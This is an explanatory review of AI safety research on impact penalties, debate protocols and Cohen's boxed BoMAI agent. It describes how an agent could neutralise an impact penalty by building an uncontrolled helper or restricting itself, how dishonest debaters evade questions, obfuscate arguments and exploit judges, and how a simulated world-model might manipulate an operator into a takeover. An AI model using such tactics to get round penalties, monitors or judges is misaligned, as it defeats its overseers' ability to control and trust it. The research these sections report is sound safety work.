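Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a grid with a blue button and a red one. The agent's task is to get a robot onto the blue button. Getting a robot onto the red button is the only auxiliary goal, and the agent's measured power depends on how quickly it could do so. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent eight squares from the red button has a measured power of 0.95⁸, or 0.663. Three parts lie next to the agent, and it can assemble them into a second robot.

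The first case uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only gains in power. An agent that never acts stays eight squares from the red button, so the baseline is 0.663. The short route to the blue button takes nine steps but passes beside the red one, where the agent's measured power would rise to 0.95. If the penalty is heavy, the agent takes a winding 28-step route that stays at least eight squares from the red button. Reaching the blue button is then worth 0.95²⁸, or 0.238.

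Now suppose that it can build the helper in five turns:

1. The agent assembles the helper without legs. It has not moved, so its measured power is still 0.663.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing while the agent is heading for the red button, and otherwise to go to the blue one. Measured power is defined by what would happen if the agent did head for the red button. In that imagined case the helper stands still, so the figure stays at 0.663.
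3. It gives the helper legs, switches it on and stays where it is.
4. The helper takes the short route. As it passes the red button it could reach it in one step, but the agent would still need eight, and the penalty depends only on the agent.

A robot reaches the blue button after 14 turns, which is worth 0.488, about twice as much as the winding route. The robot is worthwhile if the agent can build it in fewer than 19 turns.

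The trick works only if the agent gives up some control. If it could shout "go to the red button" and the helper obeyed, its measured power would jump to 0.95. The penalty therefore encourages the agent to build machines that do not take its orders, which is similar to the problem of successors that ignore a shutdown button. The designer could add the helper's power to the penalty, but would then have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong pointed out that the agent could instead send a boulder rolling down the corridor, and it makes little sense to ask what else a boulder could have chosen to do.

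The inaction baseline still limits the helper somewhat. If the red button lay across the short route, the agent's quickest way to get a robot onto it would be to wait for the helper, so the agent's measured power would climb towards 1 as the helper approached. The stepwise baseline removes this limit. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing for ever, which is identical to the baseline action, so the penalty is zero whatever the helper does. In an earlier example, Armstrong's corridor contained squares that gave any robot the power to teleport. The penalty kept the agent two moves away from them, but the helper walked straight onto one.

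Armstrong summed up his results for the three measures in tables, combined here.

| Penalty | Can the agent build a helper without paying? | Does this neutralise the penalty under the inaction baseline? | And under the stepwise baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility preservation | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

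Under the inaction baseline, twenty billion questions withstands the subagent objection because it counts changes to the world regardless of who causes them. Relative reachability withstands it because it penalises an agent for losing options, and a subagent does not reduce that penalty. Attainable utility preservation is also meant to stop the agent from gaining power, but a subagent defeats that purpose.

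The helper is the clearest example of a more general flaw. These penalties depend on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can reduce them by restricting itself. Armstrong gave the example of an agent that makes itself unable to turn while walking. It can then take the short route in person, because it could not turn off towards the red button. The formula works as written in all these cases, but its target is wrong because it limits a measurement of power rather than power itself.

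It is less certain how far this extends beyond the grid. To avoid the penalty entirely when there are many auxiliary goals, a helper has to leave the agent's prospects unchanged for all of them, and Armstrong did not prove that this is always possible. He argued that if a person could find such programs for small cases, a far more capable agent would probably find them for large ones. He also argued that the helper only has to reduce the penalty below what the agent would otherwise incur.

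### Why Armstrong wrote it twice

Armstrong first published the objection as a series of posts. He then replaced nearly all of the series with a single illustrated post, explaining that the series was messy and had hardly any examples, and that "people didn't understand it". He had also worked out some of the main ideas while writing the series.

The comments support Armstrong's argument. According to a summary written for the Alignment Newsletter, which reports on new research in the field, the trick works when an auxiliary goal does not benefit from having two agents. Armstrong replied that the condition is much weaker, since the agent needs only one helper design that leaves the goal unaffected. One reader pointed out that his table mixed up the effects of the baseline and the measure, and his later table separates them. Another, Gurkenglas, found an error in the section on delayed effects,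 which Armstrong corrected.

The forum let a critic publish a half-finished objection and have others repair it in public, which a journal would be very unlikely to allow. But nobody required him to give a clear example before readers spent time on the argument. A forum objection may get little response because few people followed it, in which case the lack of response is poor evidence that the design is sound.

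### Turner's replies

Alex Turner welcomed the write-up of the objection and called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open problem for impact measures. He also noted that Armstrong had enlarged the agent's set of actions by letting it write any program for the helper and give the helper requests. Turner thought this was legitimate but wanted it stated openly.

One commenter imagined a couple whose son Carl breaks a vase, and said that who is responsible depends on many things, including Carl's age. A robust penalty might likewise need to include much detail about the surroundings. Turner called responsibility a red herring and did not accept that simple measures were hopeless.

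In 2020 Turner proposed a different repair after thinking of a loophole much like Armstrong's, in which the agent builds a machine that watches it and restrains it whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. He suggested dropping the auxiliary goals and instead penalising the agent for becoming better able to earn its own reward. An agent usually seeks power to get more of that reward, so building a machine to limit this ability would defeat its purpose. Turner compared the idea to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips this month, but promising to fire him if he increases the factory's capacity.

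The final version of his formula counts only gains, ignores the reward from the current step, and divides the result by what the agent would lose by idling for one step. In the off-switch test, an agent using it disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less. A simple version of the original penalty had failed for every λ up to 1.

Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, objected strongly in the comments. She argued that nobody would need an impact penalty if the agent's reward were a good guide to what people want, and that the new version could no longer prevent ordinary side effects. In her example, an AI earns its reward by designing viruses in a laboratory. It would be penalised for reading biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its task, but not for letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic. She expected the agent either to do nothing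 or to maximise its reward, depending on λ, and pointed out that Turner had tried the formula only on the off-switch grid.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that the idea was coherent. Pursuing a goal over time largely means getting into a better position to achieve it, so an agent forbidden to do that can only take whatever reward is immediately available. He asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming better able to cure it. Shah thought the random auxiliary goals had been the valuable part of the design, because they gave a fairly good measure of power except in strange circumstances or when an agent was actively trying to game the measure.

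Turner answered that he was concerned with superintelligent agents, whose pursuit of power he saw as the main danger. But he accepted that critics had given good arguments that his equations did not work as well as he wanted. Krakovna and Shah had the better case on the details, and the pandemic example is hard to answer if the aim is to prevent every kind of catastrophe.

The helper problem also recurred in Turner's approach. Armstrong showed him that an agent could program the helper so that continuing to build it and pausing for a turn were equally good for the agent's reward. The helper holds the agent back for one turn if it is finished on time, but starts work at once if it is finished a turn late. Building therefore never registers as a gain, and afterwards the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty. Turner credited a forum user called Ofer with first noticing the problem, and basically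 agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis. He added that people had often declared his approach doomed over flaws he then fixed, so he would be surprised if this one proved insurmountable. But it had survived his other repairs, which suggested to him that it was harder.

This is weak reassurance, because Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that repeated patching ends when people run out of reasons to think a design unsafe, which can happen before the design is safe.

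### Wider doubts

Even a penalty without loopholes needs the right weight. One plan is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this might fail without warning, because a million small reductions could have no effect and the next could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There may be no safe weight, because news that a powerful AI had done anything could influence economic policy and the development of later AIs, and the AI would have to count that as impact.

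Turner had noticed another difficulty before he proposed attainable utility preservation. An agent that is penalized for every change in the world has a reason to stop other people from changing it. If the designer exempts changes that others cause, the agent has a reason to get other people to do its work.

Turner has also added a note to his old posts saying that they wrongly treat a reward function as the system's goal. In his view, reward is a signal that shapes what a system learns during training. If he is right, both sides of the argument are somewhat weaker. A trained system might never search for helpers that evade its penalty, but a theorem about the best way to maximise a formula would not guarantee that the system behaves well either.

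### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent designs mostly use the idea as one part of a larger objective. The fourth of Nayebi's five scores, which rewards an agent for avoiding drastic changes, is a version of attainable utility preservation that works from the agent's beliefs about the world. Nayebi's theorem assumes that every subagent copies all five scores, so it does not cover Armstrong's helper.

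*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps the comparison with a baseline action but lets designers replace the Q-values with other scores. It also replaces the fixed λ with a weight that the system adjusts as it runs to keep the rate of violations below a chosen limit. This is more principled than lowering the weight by hand, but limiting measured violations helps only to the extent that the scores detect the harm.

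*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures people's power, roughly as the number of goals they can attain, and describes the result as a hybrid of relative reachability and attainable utility. This is closer to what Krakovna and Shah wanted, because it does not use the agent's power as a stand-in for people's. A helper that took options away from people would in principle raise the measured harm no matter who had built it, provided that the agent's world model predicted what the helper would do.

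There is much less to report about agents based on language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating such agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) did test a penalty, on agents that could do favours for another team at the expense of an absent third team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also became less helpful, granting 70.5% of requests instead of 77.5%. The researchers had specified the penalised harm in advance, whereas the earlier measures were meant to protect things nobody had thought to specify. The researchers also tried automatic reports of downstream errors caused by the agents' changes, and found that these could help agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

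## Debate protocols tested with human debaters

People can test an oversight protocol by playing it like a game, whereas a critic of a utility function or an impact penalty has to imagine an agent clever enough to exploit it. In 2019 and 2020, researchers studying AI debate had people play the two AIs, told one to defend a wrong answer, and changed the rules when the dishonest player found a way to win. They fixed most of the flaws they found, and the one they could not fix has shaped later versions of the design.

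### The game and its theorem

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs through debate. Two AIs answer a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judges which said the most useful true things. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser. The design depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising someone on where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. They don't discuss beaches or temperatures, because a debate follows a single line through all the possible arguments. If both players choose their moves perfectly, the end of that line shows who would have won the whole discussion.

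To estimate how much debate could help a judge, Irving and colleagues modeled the judge as a program that can do only quick checks. Alone, the program can answer only easy questions. If an AI gives it a solution to check, it can also settle questions whose answers have short proofs. If it judges a debate between two perfect players, it can settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

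For example, suppose Alice says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob challenges the half where she is lying.

| Range | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
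| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. For the numbers up to 2^100 (more than 10^30 of them), the debate would take about 100 rounds instead of four, and the judge would still only have to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. But Bob has to know which half contains the lie, and finding it in a range that large would take an enormous amount of computation. The theorem avoids this difficulty by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, an assumption Irving and colleagues stated openly.

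Irving and colleagues ran only small experiments. In one, two search programs each named a digit, one right and one wrong, then took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to persuade an image classifier. The classifier was right 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters, compared with 59.4% with six random pixels. The researchers also played an informal version with people, about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. They warned that judges might believe whatever they already thought, or fail to follow a complicated argument, and called for experiments with human debaters.

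### Physics questions and dishonest players

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that an OpenAI team including Irving ran in the second half of 2019. The team reasoned that if debate rules could not get honest answers from a human expert, they would probably fail with a more capable AI too.

The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) Two debaters who understood the problem argued for different answers, one of them honestly, before a judge who did not. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes' reading.

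At first the researchers showed written debates to crowd workers, who tended to rush. But the debates were still unreliable even with capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team therefore stopped comparing large numbers of judgements and concentrated on the rules. They ran debates among themselves, described each failure as precisely as they could, and designed a rule to prevent it. This method found flaws quickly but produced few statistics on how often each occurred.

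The first problem was that dishonest players could evade questions. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest player asked what would happen if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest player pretended not to understand and asked a different question in return. The team replaced free discussion with rounds in which both players make a few claims and object to each other's. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

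Dishonest players then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The argument sounds reasonable only if "the iceberg" changes meaning halfway through.

| What "the iceberg" means | Does its displacement increase? | If it did, would the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes | Not necessarily |
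| The ice and the air inside it | No | Yes |

The dishonest player could defend each step with whichever meaning suited that step. The honest player had 250 characters to describe the trick, and judges often did not understand the explanation.

The team added cross-examination, which lets a player question a copy of the opponent saved at the moment of the original statement. The copy has no record of which step is now under attack, so it cannot choose whichever meaning is convenient. If its answers vary, the honest player can show the judge the contradiction. The team also proved that, with perfect debaters, cross-examination expands the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which allows exponentially long proofs.

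Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the researchers suggested that a teammate who had read only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. The challenger's own teammate would then try to tell the two answers apart, and a correct guess would win the debate for their side. A forum reader noticed that a blind guess is right half the time, so any side with less than an even chance of winning should demand a cross-examination even without a reason to question the other side. The researchers had not yet tried this version.

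In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano list further fixes. A dishonest player could keep a debate going forever by returning to the same question, so players now had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic. If neither was willing to, the debate ended. Dishonest players could also make a misleading case out of true claims, so the new rules let the honest player turn the debate to whether the claims supported the conclusion.

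To discourage exaggerated confidence, Barnes and Christiano scored players by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest player says 98% while the dishonest player says 99.99%. If the win went to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest player would win 98% of the time. Under logarithmic scoring, the dishonest player scores about 0.02 more than the honest player when the claim is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, an average of nearly 0.09 less.

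### An error that neither player can find

Elizabeth Barnes had already run into one problem in 2019, while arguing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe would squirt further. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake, and the debate rules count an argument as correct if the opponent cannot fault it.

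By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought this weakness was general and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest player can defend a false conclusion with a long argument containing a few errors that neither player can locate. The honest player knows the conclusion is false, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. The judge cannot reject every such argument, because honest arguments can be just as long, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that they contain an error.

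Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes nobody has found. The debate is about whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest player uses a primality test, a quick calculation that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest player claims that the number has no such factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a player who could always tell which one could find the smaller factor by repeating the question for about a thousand values of X, and nobody knows how to find that factor in a reasonable time. Bob would therefore have to guess which claim to challenge, unlike in the debate about primes up to 16, where he always knew which half to challenge.

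Barnes and Christiano did not expect this argument to work, since a judge could learn that finding factors is hard and testing for primes is easy. The physics debates worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest player could defend the wrong answer to every question they were studying with an argument that looked like an honest one. They wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 parts when it was less than half complete. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of something to side with the honest player on the final points, and they thought this was probably too demanding.

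The researchers concluded that people can trust a debated argument only if checking steps at random would be likely to expose its errors. If an argument has a million steps and the players have time to check 1,000, they have a 0.1% chance of finding a single wrong step that makes the conclusion false. If the conclusion would be false only when at least 1% of the steps were wrong, they would almost certainly find one of the errors. A trustworthy argument therefore has to be either short or able to withstand a few wrong steps.

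As a result, debaters with realistic computing power can establish only conclusions in the complexity class MA, which are those with a proof short enough for one debater to write out in full and for a judge to check, possibly using random choices. This is far less than PSPACE or NEXP. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that developers who can check that many steps could simply have both debaters write out their whole arguments and train a model to look for errors in them.

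The 2018 theorem is correct for debaters with unlimited computing power, and the flaw is the false assumption that real debaters have it. Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that Irving and others had noted several years earlier that the best moves in a debate might be too hard to compute. The experiments added evidence that the problem is not confined to unusual questions, since people arguing in ordinary language could often create it and the results were hard to tell from honest play. But this evidence comes from physics puzzles and a small group of players. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the errors in these arguments was told that nobody had tested this systematically.

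The same reader suggested debating whether an argument looked obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may recognise a suspicious approach from long experience but be unable to justify this to a judge. Another reader proposed that both players write out their full arguments first and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write out, and that it was probably close to how debate would run in practice.

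### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one AI writes out every step of its work, the other points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The paper proves that the honest AI can win with a practical amount of computation, even against an opponent that uses exponentially more.

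*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) gives the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The AI would have to record every judgement, such as whether each study has clear methodological flaws, in steps a person could check. The paper points out that this record could be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If the AI takes 1,000 steps and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to follow each of them, the full record has a million steps. Expanding only the disputed step would reduce this to 2,000. But the opponent may know that one of the AI's 1,000 steps is wrong without knowing which, in which case it has to expand them all. Any attempt to save work by examining only part of the argument brings back the original problem.

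### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, tried to keep this saving by giving the players different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together, instead of having to find a false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. The players divide that subclaim in the same way and repeat the process until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses them when she is wrong, and Bob's score is the opposite of hers.

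Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims that must all be true, and one is false, but neither player knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice says that one of these figures is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages zero. Saying that it is too high also averages zero. In the earlier protocols, the honest player could say only that there was an error somewhere, which was not enough, but here that claim stops Alice from profiting by her argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, whatever a dishonest Alice does, Bob can find probabilities that she cannot beat by more than a small margin on average, without needing much more computation than she does.

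A dishonest Bob can use the same answer against a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true and he says that one is false, he is completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice gains little by correcting him. The protocol partly makes up for this with larger rewards in later rounds. It also requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot cause a large error about the main claim. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if the main claim's answer has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong.

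For a claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true, ρ is 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug show it works, in a case where two-thirds do. There ρ is only 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the majority. The number of debates developers need before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for the drug claim and 100,000 for the claim with ten subclaims. The larger figure is no better than developers would get by choosing subclaims at random.

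If Alice has no sufficiently stable argument, she can lose even when she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because it still does not reward false answers. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the protocol and includes stability among the assumptions developers would have to defend.

### Objections to the stability assumption

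Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* on the Alignment Forum, where Barnes replied. She was impressed by the mathematics but thought the longer paper's title was a bit misleading, and she did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had always seen the task as distinguishing long honest arguments from dishonest ones, which a protocol that rejects both does not do. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, including ordinary mathematical proofs. She also did not think the protocol solved the examples she had published in 2020.

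Irving agreed with most of this and added that later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments with well-trained judges and a standard of near-perfect reliability, rather than a statistically significant improvement on a baseline. The theorem removes a dishonest player's reward for obfuscation, but Barnes is right that it leaves open how many true answers people would have to give up in return.

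Other readers found assumptions that the explanation had not made clear. Gurkenglas, who had also corrected one of Armstrong's posts on impact penalties, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two players are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and was surprised that the paper did not say this more plainly. Charlie Steiner asked what happens if human judges are consistently biased. Irving agreed that this could defeat the protocol and called it a big issue.

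The 2025 version also showed how to make an argument stable by supporting each claim with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post by a 14-year-old, examines what happens if the evidence isn't independent. Suppose there are 11 pieces of evidence, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000. If all 11 rely on the same faulty source, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more evidence from that source does not help. A judge who checks the pieces one at a time sees the same error rate in both cases. The post credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with having already pointed out that independence is hard to verify, and asks readers to check its calculations.

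These criticisms did not concern the proof, which turned out to contain an error. None of the 17 comments that readers left on the forum post in its first few months mentioned it. In the July 2026 version of the paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the main theorem was wrong because of how they had defined stability. The old definition used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error, and are now co-authors.

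### Models as debaters

Most recent experiments use language models as both debaters and judges, which allows far more debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in a judge's accuracy from training models to debate. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used mathematics problems to compare debate with training a single model to score well with a model judge. Without debate, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers soon peaked and fell. Training with debate reduced this problem.

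The results from 2026 are more mixed. *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026) found that training made the models' answers more accurate but also taught them to exploit the judge. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) selected the answers that a weaker judge preferred on programming, reasoning and formal proof tasks. Longer debates made the judge harder to exploit, but improving both debaters together worked no better than improving one against a fixed critic, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a critic at all. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate did better than consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, only if the judge was capable enough.

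Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to train language models on the complete prover-estimator protocol, using multiple-choice questions about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but the training still failed. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theorem, which describes players who have found their best strategies, and how models learn, and they do not think larger models alone would fix it. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on the theorem to predict what training will produce, although the result does not contradict it.

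*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that the judge needs to read only a tiny part of a debate, such as 23 bits for a calculation with about a million elementary steps. But this result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it does not help an honest player who cannot find the error. A correct verdict also may not be all that people want from a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a debater can win honestly and still choose its arguments to influence what else the judge learns.

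## A safety theorem opened to paid comments before publication

Brown-Cohen and Irving took their debate theorem to the Alignment Forum after writing the paper. Six years earlier, Michael Cohen had offered to pay the forum's readers to criticise a safety proof before publication. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), he announced an algorithm that would, in the long run, match human intelligence and be "benign". He believed the argument was correct but did not want it cited or added to the academic record until the forum had responded. He had already submitted it to a conference but could still edit or withdraw it.

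### A sealed room and a short-sighted agent

A reinforcement learner that could take control of its own reward would have a reason to do so, and to stop people from taking it back. Cohen's design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards between 0 and 1. Its time is divided into episodes, and it tries to maximise only its reward for the current one. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for the time that was left.

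Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) explain in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* why this setup should remove the agent's incentive to seek power. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's rewards are fixed, so nothing that happens outside can affect those rewards.

The agent predicts its rewards using world-models, programs that take in its actions and produce the observations and rewards that would follow. It starts with a prior over a vast class of these programs, updates the prior on what it sees, and plans each episode with the most probable program. In some early episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead. Cohen wanted a person to guide exploration because an agent curious enough to explore everything by itself "has to try killing everyone just to check". Cohen and colleagues proved that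 the chance of calling on the mentor falls to zero and that the agent ends up earning at least as much reward as the mentor would. No real computer could run the algorithm, since it has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives.

The room is not enough by itself, because the agent also needs the right world-model. Suppose the operator enters a reward of 0.4 and the computer stores it in a memory cell. One world-model predicts what the operator enters, and another predicts what the cell contains. Both have been right so far, because nobody has tampered with the cell. But an agent that plans with the second model might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that changes the cell to 1.

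Cohen's first version tried to exclude the second model by giving slow world-models less weight. A model that tracks the memory cell has to simulate events outside the room, some of them irrelevant, so it should take longer to run. The set-up also included an antechamber that could give the departing operator amnesia. The proof needed four assumptions:

- The true world is among the programs the agent considers.
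- Simulating irrelevant outside events costs time (the Useless Computation Assumption).
- The language for measuring simplicity gives natural hypotheses shorter descriptions than contrived ones (the Natural Prior Assumption).
- The rewards a world-model predicts correspond in a certain way to features of the real world.

The theorem shows that if the penalty on slow models is severe enough, there is almost certainly some episode after which the agent always plans with a world-model that gives it no reason to influence the outside world. It does not establish when that episode comes.

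### The offer and the eight prizes

Cohen opened a comment thread for each assumption, and others for the box, general confusions, minor concerns, praise and donations to the prize pool. He promised to pay out a total of at least $365 or $15 per comment, whichever was less. He judged the comments himself, and if one reader found an error and another repaired it, he expected to pay both about the same.

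| Comment | Critic | Prize | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated aliens who predict accurately may have a short description | Wei Dai | $120 | False assumption |
| The prior ignores the work of producing a world-model | Paul Christiano | $90 | Wrong target |
| Manipulating the operator could do damage outside by accident | Wei Dai | $40 | Wrong target |
| Simulated aliens can turn a simple world-model into a fast one | Paul Christiano | $35 | False assumption |
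| "Benign" claims too much | Wei Dai | $20 | Wrong target |
| Answers only have to look good to the operator | Paul Christiano | $20 | Wrong target |
| The agent might simulate beings who suffer | cousin_it | $20 | Wrong target |
| A model can reuse its simulation of the operator's thoughts | David Krueger | $20 | False assumption |

The prizes totaled $365, of which $325 went to Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on the forum, and Christiano, one of the designers of AI debate. The three comments about assumptions earned $175, and the five about the guarantee earned $190. Nobody won a prize for finding an error in the proof. That is only weak evidence that the proof was sound, because Cohen had not opened a thread for its individual steps, and Dai said in an early comment that he had not yet read most of the mathematics.

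Cohen responded differently to two objections that won smaller prizes. When cousin_it asked how the agent would know not to run simulations full of suffering, Cohen answered that it wouldn't, and that someone would have to add this feature. Krueger's objection was harder to settle. He argued that to predict the operator, a world-model may have to simulate the operator imagining what will happen after leaving the room. A model that tracks the memory cell could reuse that work, so it might not be slower. Cohen replied that the reuse would never be perfect and that his argument needed only a small difference in speed. He admitted that he had looked for a simpler assumption that would imply this difference but had not managed to formalise it.

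### Dai's simulated aliens

Dai's $120 objection started from the fact that the real world is quantum-mechanical, and the known ways of simulating it on an ordinary computer take exponentially many steps. The true world-model would therefore be so slow that the agent might never collect enough evidence to favour it. Dai asked which program would rank highest in the meantime.

One candidate was a program containing an alien superintelligence. The superintelligence predicts the operator's behaviour so well that its program becomes the agent's leading world-model. It then changes its predictions so that the agent prints something that takes control of the operator's mind, and it uses the operator to take over our universe.

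Cohen replied that such a program would be wasteful, because the aliens must use some prediction method and a program containing only that method would run faster. Dai answered that the faster program might also be much longer. He drew an analogy to the shortest program that would get a robot from a planet without technology to another star. A list of solutions to every engineering problem along the way would probably be longer than the code for an AI that has the goal of reaching the star and solves each problem as it comes up. Similarly, it may take fewer bits to specify aliens with a reason to invent a prediction method than to write out the method.

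The result depends on how heavily the prior penalises slowness relative to length. In the following example, which uses invented figures, each bit of handicap halves a program's starting weight.

| World-model | Length in bits | Steps per episode | Handicap at 0.01 bits per step | Handicap at 10⁻¹² bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction method alone | 10,000 | 1 million | 20,000 | 10,000 |
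| Aliens who invent the method | 1,500 | 3 million | 31,500 | 1,500 |
| True physics | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | about 10¹³ | 2,000 |

With the heavy penalty, the method alone ranks above the aliens, but true physics ranks so low that the agent would practically never adopt it. The light penalty raises true physics enough that the agent could adopt it, but it also ranks the aliens above everything else.

Cohen expected an agent with too heavy a penalty to be useless rather than dangerous, so he suggested starting with a heavy penalty and gradually reducing it. Dai pointed out that nobody knew how wide the safe range of penalties was, or whether an agent within it would be clever enough to be useful, and that finding out by trial and error could be fatal.

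Christiano's $35 comment strengthened the concern about aliens. He argued that a fast approximation of physics may take far more bits to write down than the exact laws. Aliens who discover the exact laws can work out the approximation by reasoning, so their program needs to specify only the exact laws. Cohen answered that a program that does science must be shorter than one that does science and then acts against its user, but he granted that the Natural Prior Assumption might have to specify a sufficiently severe penalty.

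None of this contradicts the theorem. As Christiano noted, the aliens can cause trouble any finite number of times. Every false prediction lowers their program's weight, so they must eventually stop if people get through enough episodes without a disaster. Dai had asked for a bound on how long this would take, but added that the answer might be only academic if a single bad episode could be disastrous.

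### Christiano's lookup table

The first version of the prior gave a world-model with description s a weight of roughly

2^(−K(s)) × β^(number of steps per episode),

where K(s) is the length of the shortest program that writes out s, and β is a number below 1 that sets the penalty for slowness. Christiano noticed that the formula charges for running the world-model but not for the time it takes to write out its description. It resembles an exam that limits how long candidates can write but lets them bring in finished answers.

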